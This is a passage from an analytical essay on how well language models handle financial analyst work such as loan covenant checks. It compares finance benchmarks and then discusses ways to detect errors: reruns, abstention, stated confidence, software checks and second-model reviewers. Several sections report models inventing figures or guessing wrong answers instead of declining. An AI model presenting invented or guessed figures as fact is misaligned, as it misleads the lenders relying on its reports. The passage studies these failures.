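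A model that is right 95% of the time would therefore produce a flawless 20-value table only about one time in three.

FinIndices doesn't fit this formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.61% of the single values right with the formula. The tables average 7.75 values, and 0.7961 to the power 7.75 is about 17%. The exact prediction depends on the mix of table sizes, because short tables are easier, but with that average and 2 to 20 values per table it cannot exceed about 43%. Gemini actually completed 70.70% of the tables.

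One reason is probably that errors cluster. A model that misunderstands an indicator will usually get it wrong for every period, so the errors spoil one table instead of several. This raises the average score, but it also makes the other values in a row a poor check on any one of them, since they may all contain the same mistake.

The other reason is that the two sets of questions differ. Many table values are simple, such as retained earnings, which is the sum of two lines. If errors were independent, Gemini would need to get about 96% of the table values right to reach its score, which is quite possible for such simple values. FinIndices alone can't separate the two reasons, because its single-value questions and its tables don't cover the same figures from the same accounts.

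*LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It uses annual reports averaging 126,000 tokens, mostly from companies listed in the United States, and tests whether models can find reported figures such as revenue and total assets, with no calculation needed. Four small open models first answered questions about one figure at a time, with the whole report as input, and then were asked to extract all 31 figures at once. The percentages below are the shares of individual values that the models got right, so partly correct answers receive partial credit.

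| Model | One figure at a time | All figures at once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 77.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 87.9% | 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 65.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 15.0% | 65.5% |

Three of the four models were 14 to 47 points less accurate when asked to extract everything at once than when asked single questions about the same reports. This supports the claim that producing a table is harder in itself. The exception, Nemotron, repeatedly got the units wrong when answering single questions, and the stricter format of the full extraction suppressed that error. All four are small models that a firm can run on its own machines, so the drop may be smaller for leading models.

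Errors in reference answers compound in the same way, because one wrong reference value makes a whole table impossible to pass. This may explain an odd result in FinIndices. On a separate development set that the experts had not checked, Gemini scored 69.05% on single values and only 26.57% on tables, both with the formula. If one reference value in eight were wrong there and the questions were otherwise as hard as those in the test set, Gemini's expected scores would be about 70% on single values and 25% on tables. This is only an inference, but it is a good reason to rely only on the 640 checked questions.

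### Finding the figures and understanding them

FinIndices supplies every statement an answerable question needs, so a model never has to search for a document. *Fin-RATE* also tests document search. Its 7,500 questions draw on 2,472 American filings from 43 companies. A third concern one passage, a third compare companies and a third follow one company over several years. In the first experiment, 17 models received exactly the passages they needed. An answer counted as correct only if three language models, in their combined judgment, found it complete and free of errors.

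| Questions about | Average of 17 models, correct | GPT-5 with web search, correct | GPT-5 with web search, wrong | Human experts, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 28.8% | 43.0% | 15.4% | 92.4% |
| Several companies | 10.1% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 82.7% |
| Several years | 14.4% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 85.9% |

Most models did much worse once a question went beyond one passage. GPT-5 got the same share of questions right on all three types, but its share of answers with actual errors was almost twice as high for questions about several companies as for questions about one passage. Nearly all its remaining answers were incomplete. In one failure, a model credited Cadiz with another company's improving liquidity, when Cadiz's own cash position had deteriorated. In another, a model found the right two percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned them to the wrong years.

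In the second experiment, search software gave the models the five passages it ranked highest. With the best search method for each type of question, GPT-5 correctly answered 26.2% of the questions about one passage, 18.8% of those about several years and 10.8% of those about several companies. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search missed at least one of the companies. The search tools were ordinary, and a better system would surely find more.

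The search method also affected which mistakes were likely. On questions about several years, searching by exact words found passages from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for searching by meaning. Searching by meaning covered several companies more often, but still in only 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for exact words. Combining the two methods usually did worse than using the better one alone, because they returned almost no passages in common.

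Spörer, at the University of St. Gallen, also separated finding the relevant passages from interpreting them, using annual reports, some of 700 pages or more. Failed searches accounted for 48.9% of the failures across the twenty models he tested, and misreading the passages for 44.7%. Some questions were easy once a model had the right passage, such as Toyota's legal form, which all twenty gave correctly. Only two gave the right revenue growth for the Indian lender Bajaj Finance, and six invented a figure. Bajaj's report spreads the data over several tables with different fiscal-year conventions.

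Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy in Spörer's test, 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for people who answered such questions from the full reports. The comparison favours the model because only the human score includes the work of finding the information. Counting failed searches lowers Opus 4.6 to about 74%, well below the human score. However, the annotators had no time pressure and were told to check every answer twice, so analysts with a deadline would probably score below 82.8%.

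These figures also depend on the version of the test. According to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.6% on the first version, above the human score. It scored 76.6% on the updated version, which had changes to the questions, reference answers and grading.

*FinDeepIndicator* (2026), which has models build 234 indicators from data they must collect themselves, also identifies data collection as the main bottleneck. Better search is an obvious remedy, but it can introduce new errors. The St. Gallen researchers had a language model map the facts in each report and summarize groups of related facts, so that the system could search the map and summaries instead of the raw text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its rate of invented information rose by 6.1 points.

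## Whole analyst assignments instead of single questions

Checking a covenant is usually one step in a longer assignment. The analyst finds the filings, chooses between sources that disagree, builds a spreadsheet and recommends what to do about the loan, so a figure picked in the first hour can determine the recommendation. Benchmarks for agents are closer to this work than benchmarks that ask a single question and supply the right page. Anthropic quoted one of these agent benchmarks, Vals AI's Finance Agent, when it launched its finance agents.

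### How Finance Agent works

The agent receives a question about listed companies and must find the documents itself. Vals AI gives it tools to search the SEC's filings database and the web, open a page, and query the text it has opened. Finance experts wrote and reviewed the 537 questions in version 1.1 of the benchmark. The published scores come only from 337 of them, which stay private.

In one example, the agent had to calculate how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. This meant opening two annual reports, adding up three monthly figures from each and comparing the totals, 5,477,608 and 1,165,827 shares. The agent's answer, a fall of 78.72%, matched the expert's 79% and passed.

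The answer also gave an unrequested explanation, that Netflix bought fewer shares largely because the price had risen. But the prices in the same answer imply that Netflix cut its spending from about $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion. At the 2024 prices, $2.5 billion would still have bought about 3.2 million shares, nearly three times what Netflix bought, so the price explains only part of the fall. Version 1.1 scored the final answer, so the bad explanation didn't lower the score, though it would have mattered in a credit memo.

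Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions, 450 of them in the private test set, and adds a calculator and share-price data to the agent's tools. Each question now has a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must include, and an answer that fails one scores zero. Any other answer earns the weighted average of its checks. Three language models judge each answer. Each agent takes the test three times, with two hours per question.

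### Scores from different versions

When the first version came out in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 48.3%, as The Decoder reported. By 19 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* with 69.47%. The steps in between look odd:

| Version | When | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | o3 | 48.3% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| 2 | At launch | | about 52% |
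| 2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

Scores are lower in the third row than in the second because the test got harder, not because models got worse at finance. Version 2 dropped the easy categories, such as looking up one quarter's revenue, and added harder ones, such as comparing the prices paid in past takeovers. It also narrowed the tolerance for rounding, so some answers that used to pass now fail.

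Version 1.1 was also a different test from version 1. Vals AI had experts recheck the data, replaced phrases like "current year" with fixed dates, and changed the search tool and the grading model. It then reran every model.

The 21-point difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't measure progress. Neither does the 12-point difference between June and November, which reflects both better models and the changes between versions 2 and 2.1. Scores are comparable only within a version unless somebody runs the same model on both versions.

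Scores also differ widely between kinds of work, which the average doesn't show. On version 2 in June, the best scores were above 70% for general calculations, which include debt ratios, between 45% and 50% for adjusting reported figures, and about 23% for building financial models. Checking the covenant on the 380 million loan could fall into either of the first two categories. If the contract uses EBITDA as the company reports it, the check is a debt ratio. But many contracts define their own EBITDA, with items to add back, and then the check involves adjusting reported figures, which models got right much less often.

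### Assignments that take a person 27 hours

Finance Agent's questions still have fairly short answers. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tests longer work with 21 assignments in investment banking and private equity (the business of buying whole companies, often with borrowed money), each of which takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. The agent gets a short request and a folder of about 19 files, including contracts, spreadsheets, emails and chats, some of which contradict each other. Graders then check its work against an average of 84 criteria, which cover the results, how the agent reached them and the judgement it used.

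In the published sample task, a firm is deciding what to offer for a company called Corliss. The seller's side wants 50.5 million dollars at completion, plus 3 million later if two parts both go into production. The reference solution goes roughly like this:

- Corliss has sustainable earnings of 7.52 million dollars, and similar companies are worth 8.735 times their earnings, which makes the business worth about 65.7 million. After debt and a working-capital adjustment, the most the buyer may pay is 53.9 million.
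- One of the similar companies ends its year in March, so the analyst takes its earnings for the year to March 2025, subtracts the nine months to December 2024 and adds the nine months to December 2025. This is the trailing-twelve-month calculation from the covenant check.
- Both parts need one shared approval (95% likely) and then a field trial each (90% likely). The chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%, which is below the firm's 80% threshold, so the analyst leaves their earnings out.
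- The buyer may choose the completion date. Waiting until 1 April 2026 lowers the price that the shareholders' terms require from 52.058 million to 50.803 million, and the analyst recommends offering that in cash.

The third step shows why the agent's method needs checking too. An agent that counted the shared approval once for each part would get (0.95 × 0.90)² = 73.1%. That is also below 80%, so its decision would be right, but the same method would give the wrong decision on a similar deal with a 75% threshold.

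GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting met 57.6% of the criteria, the highest score among the 22 configurations tested. The interval around that score is wide (49.5% to 66.2%) because there were 21 tasks, and the next three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were statistically tied with it.

Many of the failures resembled the FinIndices errors. In a lending task, agents did the arithmetic correctly when working out how much a company could borrow, but they started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task on drug royalties, they applied the payment caps correctly, but to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel.

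Hahn and colleagues also found that some agents had the decisive fact but didn't use it. In one acquisition task, choosing a later closing date would have saved the buyer 1.25 million dollars, the same amount as in the Corliss task. Several agents had noted the buyer's right to choose the date, yet every attempt by the leading models missed the saving. This failure is hard for a reviewer to catch because the relevant clause appears in the agent's notes and the arithmetic is correct.

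The 57.6% score does not translate directly into a level of competence. The criteria count equally, so missing a label lowers the score as much as missing the closing date, and one wrong input early on can make a model fail many criteria. Hahn and colleagues report no human score on the same tasks. They also switched off the tool that lets an agent ask the user questions so that every run could finish by itself, whereas a junior analyst who was unsure about the closing date would have asked.

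Low cost is the best argument for using these agents despite their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol met 54.3% of the criteria at an average cost of $1.17 per task. If an analyst can correct such a draft in much less than 27 hours, it may be worth having.

### Right formulas around wrong numbers

A grader can check a spreadsheet formula separately from its result, which makes the split between method and input easy to measure. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* has 51 private tasks in which an agent builds a financial model that would take an expert at least five hours. Each agent does every task twice, once in a template with the layout already there and once from an empty workbook.

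Starting from an empty workbook, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the checks on formulas and 61% of the checks on numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, which led the ranking in October 2026, passed 89% and 64%. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if those cells contain the wrong numbers. In the covenant example, "debt divided by earnings" is a correct formula, but it gives 4.13 if the earnings cell contains the doubled half-year figure.

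Valuations and models of debt-funded takeovers, which are long chains of linked calculations, were among the weakest categories for most agents. The agents did best on summaries of supplied data, where an error doesn't carry into other calculations. Vals AI warns that a high score means substantial but incomplete work that is not ready to send to a client.

Agents mostly get the formulas right, so a reviewer would do better to trace the typed-in figures back to the filings than to check the formulas, though tracing the figures is slower and much duller.

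### One test as a forecast of another

For some models, scores on Finance Agent do not even roughly predict scores on DeepFinance, which suggests that Finance Agent does not measure a general skill at analyst work.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | 54.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.43% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.82% | 54.3% |
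| GPT-6 Astra | 60.43% | 57.6% |

Inkling 2 Small, which costs 18 cents a question, ranked sixth on Finance Agent, level with models that cost 20 to 50 times as much. On the longer assignments, it met about half as many criteria as the leaders. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on DeepFinance but 31st on Finance Agent. Among the 13 models that appear both on DeepFinance and in the top 38 on Finance Agent, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.2. Including weaker models would probably raise it, since a model that is bad at everything scores low on both.

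The software around the models also differed. Vals AI runs every model with the same tools, whereas Hahn and colleagues ran each in the agent software its users are most likely to have, such as OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models. Part of Astra's lead on DeepFinance may therefore come from Codex, and a model's leaderboard score may not carry over when a bank runs it in its own system.

A lender that picked a model from the Finance Agent leaderboard to save money could easily choose Inkling 2 Small, with seemingly good reason. This is the clearest evidence that the test does not resemble the job, at least when the test consists of research questions and the job is to assess a whole deal.

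### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

The percentages above for DeepFinance and the Excel benchmark all include partial credit. Finance Agent v2 also reports the share of answers that pass every check, which is 11 to 13 points lower than the partial-credit score across the leaderboard. In June the leader scored 57.86% with partial credit, but every model got fewer than 46% of the answers completely right. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, which counts a question only if the model solves it on all five attempts. The best model scored 54%.

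Partial credit can be a useful measure for an employer whose analyst will finish the work, but it may overstate the time saved. An answer that is 60% complete saves some time if the analyst can tell which 40% is missing, but it may save none if she has to recheck everything to find out.

All-or-nothing scoring suits work that nobody will finish or recheck afterward, but with long lists of criteria it is as strict as it was for the FinIndices tables. Someone who met each of 84 independent criteria 99% of the time would meet all of them on only 43% of assignments.

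A faulty criterion can also fail a good answer, as may have happened in Finance Agent v2. The question was whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2025 or 2020. Insurers owe these rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The model answered that Centene as a whole spent enough in both years, but that the rules apply to each plan in each state, and that one subsidiary had to pay 87.5 million dollars in Missouri in 2025. It scored 60 because two checks required an answer that Centene owed no rebate in either year. If the Missouri payment is real, the model's answer was better than the required one, yet it would have scored zero under the strict rule.

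A supervisor looking at a loan decision would care more about whether the figures behind it were right than about completeness. Finance Agent's dealbreakers come close to testing this, but Vals AI doesn't publish how often answers fail them, and the rate can't be worked out exactly from the two published scores. If 46% of answers are flawless, the other 12 points of the partial-credit score must come from answers that passed every dealbreaker but missed something smaller. If such answers earn 60% each, as the Centene one did, they make up about 20% of the total, and around a third of all answers have a wrong or missing fact that the whole answer depends on. If they earn 90% each, the share of answers that fail a dealbreaker is about 41%.

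Either figure would be alarming for a model working alone, and more useful to a lender than the 57.86%. A lender writing its own test could get such a figure directly by deciding in advance which items the model must get right to pass. For the covenant check, these would be the contract's definition of EBITDA, the period, the debt figure and the verdict. Memo formatting can earn partial credit.

### Complaints from a live product

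Experts made up or adapted all of these tasks for a test. Records of what goes wrong for real customers would be better evidence of whether a test resembles the job. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Gulati, Singhania and colleagues, March 2026) seems to offer some, describing 432 negatively rated answers from a financial assistant in live use.

The paper does not say how many answers the assistant gave in total, and 432 bad answers out of 5,000 would be a very different finding from 432 out of five million. It also does not break the bad answers down by type. User ratings miss the most dangerous errors, since a user who believed a wrong debt ratio of 4.13 would have no reason to complain. Some users will also have marked down correct answers that they didn't like.

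Who made the study also matters. All eleven contributors are at The Future University, whose course page, *Welcome to Investing using AI Bootcamp*, promises to teach people how to design a portfolio with "100x growth potential in the next decade". The benchmark compares GPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude with a specialised product called SuperInvesting, which comes first in four of the five categories. The paper doesn't say who owns SuperInvesting, or which product the 432 answers came from. Its abstract mentions more than 95 questions, but its introduction mentions 71.

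One of its worked examples is instructive regardless of who funded the work. It asked what shares of the earnings of Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, come from its oil-to-chemicals, telecoms and retail businesses. GPT answered 43%, 28% and 29%, and concluded that the three make up all of Reliance's EBITDA. These percentages add up to 100, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. Gemini and SuperInvesting put the three at about 88% to 90% combined, because Reliance has other businesses too.

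### The reply that scores are rising fast

Supporters of deployment can fairly object that these scores go out of date quickly. The top score on Finance Agent rose from 48.3% in 2025 to 64.37% in May 2026, though the two versions of the benchmark differ somewhat. On version 2 alone, the best score rose from about 52% at launch to 57.86% by early June. A bank that decided against agents because of o3's result would have judged them by a model that nobody would choose now.

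The Excel benchmark allows a cleaner comparison, because all its scores up to October 2026 come from one version. These are the results for four successive releases of Claude Opus, in percent:

| Model | Overall | With a template | From an empty workbook | Number checks, empty workbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 63.73 | 60.4 | 67.0 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.37 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 61 |
| Opus 5 | 73.56 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 65 |
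| Opus 5.5 | 75.94 | 81.4 | 70.5 | 64 |

The overall score rose by 12 points, a large gain for a few releases of one model. Most of the gain came from the template tasks, which improved by 21 points, while the score on tasks that start from an empty workbook rose by 3.5. The score on the number checks rose only from 60% to 64%, and the ten highest-ranked models from all developers score between 60% and 65%.

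A bank that checks hundreds of covenants has a standard spreadsheet for it, so the template tasks resemble its work more than the empty workbook does. On the template tasks, Opus 5.5 matched the expert's values in about four cells out of five. An agent starting from an empty workbook may also fail the number checks because it chose a different but defensible assumption, which a fixed layout makes less likely.

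The grading may also have caused the plateau on number checks, as it may have on CorpFin. GPT-5.4 Mini, an older and smaller model, judged the workbooks until Vals AI replaced it with GPT-6 Luna in version 1.1 of the benchmark. If scores on the number checks jump under the new judge, the old one was holding them down. If they stay near 64%, the agents still have trouble finding the right inputs, and a lender could not infer from a few more points on the headline score that this has changed.

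## Noticing a wrong answer without the answer key

Benchmark makers can count a model's mistakes because they have the reference answers. A lender using a model to check the covenant on the 380 million loan has no reference answer, so it has to look for signs of error, such as answers that change from one run to the next, uncertainty expressed in the output, figures that fail a software check, or disagreement with a second model's answer. In the inequality p × (1 − d) × L + K < B, d is the share of errors that someone notices in time, and it depends on these signs.

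### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but outputs still vary a little. The computer processes many users' requests together, which can introduce small rounding differences that change a word and everything after it.

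If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in one run, the chance that it is right in all of k independent runs is pᵏ. With p at 80%, that is 51% for three runs and 33% for five. In practice p differs between questions, and the average over a benchmark does not show how it varies.

Suppose two models are both right on 80% of covenant checks, and their only wrong answer is the doubled half-year figure. Model A is right 80% of the time on every file. Model B is always right on 80% of the files and always wrong on the rest.

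| Three runs per file | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Right three times in a row | 51% | 80% |
| All three answers agree | 52% | 100% |
| Wrong, among files where all three agree | 1.5% | 20% |

Model B looks more dependable, but rerunning it reveals none of its errors. Model A's errors nearly always show up as a disagreement between runs, but an analyst then has to review 48% of the files. Real models fall somewhere between the two, so rerunning them catches only the errors that vary between runs.

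*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency as the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 0.36 and model B would score 1, so a high score doesn't mean that errors are easy to notice.

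One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on general assistant tasks and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. All of them had low consistency. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

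Many models were also sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of an instruction. A lender could make use of this defect by rewording the question between runs, which might expose some errors that a model would repeat every time if the wording stayed the same.

### Consistency in financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on database queries, summaries for clients and questions about banks' annual reports. With the temperature at zero, two small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced identical text in all 16 runs. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, did so 12.5% of the time (interval 3.5% to 36%). Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the small models suit all regulated tasks and classify the largest as non-compliant.

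I don't think that follows from their results. They compare the text character by character, so a reworded answer with the same content counts as different, and a wrong answer repeated 16 times scores 100%. Their separate test for changed figures allows a difference of 5%, so ratios of 3.9 and 4.05 would count as the same answer even if one complies with a covenant and the other breaches it. One of the two small models, Granite, comes from IBM, where both researchers work.

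A later study by Khatchadourian (2026), *Replayable Financial Agents*, compares decisions instead of wording, which is closer to what a bank needs to know. In one of its two tasks, an agent investigates an invented alert about a transaction and decides whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate it further. These are the shares of alerts on which every run gave the same decision:

| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision every time |
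|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68% |

The models are old, and the table overstates the consistency of the last four, because full agreement is more likely with fewer runs. If a model chooses one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight. Some of the agreement may also be artificial, because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer.

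Runs that end in the same decision can still take different steps to reach it. In the second task, which concerned faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade was recorded at a negative price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a human.

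The loan has the same problem, since the borrower complies under both the trailing-twelve-month earnings of 100 and the outdated 2025 earnings of 104. A lender that compares only the verdicts would think the two runs agree. Comparing the earnings figures as well takes almost no extra work and would expose the difference.

### How often models guess

Abstention, in which a model declines to answer, can also indicate a likely error. A model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong answers a smaller share of cases, called its coverage, but has a lower error rate on the cases it answers.

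Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

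These rates are easy to misread. Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong, because the questions it got right are not in the denominator. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which amounts to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the remaining figures can be worked out from that:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
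|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's, so it must be between 65% and 79%. This means Astra answers 12% to 21% of all questions incorrectly.

Opus 5.5 is seven points more accurate than Carbon, but someone who relied on Opus 5.5's answers would be wrong about three times as often. Fable 5.2 has a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right. Compared with Carbon, Fable gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions and about seven more wrong ones. When declining to answer does no harm, Fable is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

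AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, whereas a covenant check comes with documents, so these rates are only weak evidence of how the models would behave on loan files. There, a model should decline when a document is missing, as the nine-month reports are in FinIndices. Abstention doesn't help when a model doubles half-year earnings, because the model has an earnings figure and a method, so nothing prompts it to decline.

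### Stated confidence

A lender could also ask the model how confident it is in each answer and send the low-confidence ones to an analyst. This works only if the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence.

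Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer gets a perfect 1, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers to recheck.

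Suppose such a model does 1,000 covenant checks and gets 50 wrong, and an analyst has time to recheck 200. If the model's confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong, the 200 least confident answers might include 40 of the errors, leaving ten among the other 800, or 1.25%. If its confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 200 would include about ten errors, and about 5% of the rest would still be wrong.

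Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude models. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The general assistant tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, so they are more like an analyst's work than customer-service tasks such as changing a flight booking. A lender should test a confidence threshold on its own old files, where the right answers are already known, before relying on it.

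### What ordinary software can check

Ordinary software gives the same result every time, so it works well alongside a language model, most simply by doing the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 work out how to solve FinanceReasoning's 238 hard problems, ignored the numbers it produced, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn the reasoning for each problem into a program. The score rose from 83.2% for R1 alone to 87.8%.

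The pair corrected 91.7% of R1's calculation errors, which matches 11 out of 12. R1 had missed 40 questions, and 11 more right answers would produce exactly the higher score. If the figures arose this way, better arithmetic could not have fixed the other 28 or so misses. The split was similar in a separate sample of 40 hard problems that R1 failed when it wrote its own programs. R1 used the wrong formula in 14, misunderstood the problem in eight and copied the wrong number in three. The other 15 were calculation errors, which running code does not eliminate because a program can still round too early or mix up units.

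Supplying the formula helps with a different kind of error. GPT-4o's score on the hard problems rose from 83.2% to 91.6% when it received relevant functions from a library that finance experts had checked. A lender can go further and build the covenant formula into its software, so the model only has to supply the inputs. Neither method would prevent the false breach on the 380 million loan, because 380 divided by 92 does equal 4.13.

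Software can also test whether the figures fit together. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the two halves of a year must add up to the whole. If a model misreads one line of a balance sheet, the total will usually be off. But an identity tests only the figures in it, and the doubled earnings of 92 don't appear in any statement.

Listed companies in the United States also file their accounts with machine-readable tags that give the account, period and unit of each figure, so software can look up every number a model copied. This would catch a model that read earnings of 46 million as 64 million, but not the doubling, because the 46 is correct and the mistake comes afterwards. Accounting standards don't define EBITDA, so the software may have to check each line that makes it up. A privately owned borrower may not file tagged accounts.

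The lender can catch this particular mistake by requiring the system to return each earnings figure with its start and end dates, and having software confirm that together they cover the latest twelve months exactly once. The trailing-twelve-month calculation passes this check, but doubling the January to June 2026 figure fails because it counts those months twice.

| Error in the covenant check | Running code | Accounting identities | Tagged filings | Date check |
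|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 380 by 100 and gets 3.6 | Prevents it | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it |
| Copies 46 as 64 | Misses it | Sometimes catch it | Catch it | Misses it |
| Doubles the half-year earnings | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it | Catches it |
| Uses the 2025 earnings | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it | Catches it |
| Ignores the contract's own definition of EBITDA | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it |

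The date check is easy to write, but checks like these can be written only after somebody has thought of the mistake. Finding the error in the last row requires a person or another model to read the contract.

### A second model as the checker

A second model can read the contract and the memo together and describe in plain language anything that looks wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using 973 documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors were simple, such as an impossible date. Finding the reasoning errors required comparing distant passages, as when a report claimed growth of 10.9% but its own table showed 5.7%.

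To get credit, a model had to pick out the sentence and name the type of error. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were really wrong in the way the model named, and recall is the share of planted errors that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). These are the results on reasoning errors for the two best models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
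|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 22.6% | 29.1% |

For every 100 reasoning errors in the documents, GPT-4o found 57 and raised about 145 false alarms. People doing the same task found 44, but about 85% of their flags were correct. A reviewer who gets more than two false alarms for each real error will probably start to skim the flags. F1 scores also fell with document length, from about 40% at 2,500 words to about 17% at 50,000, and credit agreements are often longer than that.

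The scoring is strict, since a model that found the right sentence but named the wrong type of error got no credit. On the other hand, GPT-4o had an advantage, because He and colleagues used it to write the errors and to screen out unsuitable ones. The bigger limitation is that GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the benchmark includes none of the leading models of 2026, which would almost certainly score higher. The 38% is therefore a poor estimate of what a checker can do today. It is still worth testing any newer checker for difficulty with long documents and for false alarms.

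Skill at answering financial questions did not carry over to finding errors. Fin-R1, a small model trained for financial reasoning, had an overall F1 of 3.2%, compared with 9.9% for the general model that He and colleagues used as its baseline. Training on the error-detection task itself raised Qwen3-14B's overall score by 10.7 points.

How the lender sets up the second model probably matters as much as which model it chooses. A checker that sees "380 ÷ 92 = 4.13" may confirm only the division. If it receives only the filings and the contract and does the calculation from scratch, a different result is a warning that the first answer may be wrong. But two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar text, and then their agreement is as misleading as model B's three identical runs.

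### Invented figures

Some errors are not misreadings at all, because the figure appears nowhere in the source. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented figures by how hard they are to detect:

- An overt invention is an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by their format and look for them in the source.
- A covert but explicit invention is a number in ordinary professional style, such as "growth of 11%". Someone has to compare it with the source to see whether anything supports it.
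- An implicit invention contains no number, such as a claim that a company "maintained stable debt levels". Detecting it requires understanding both texts.

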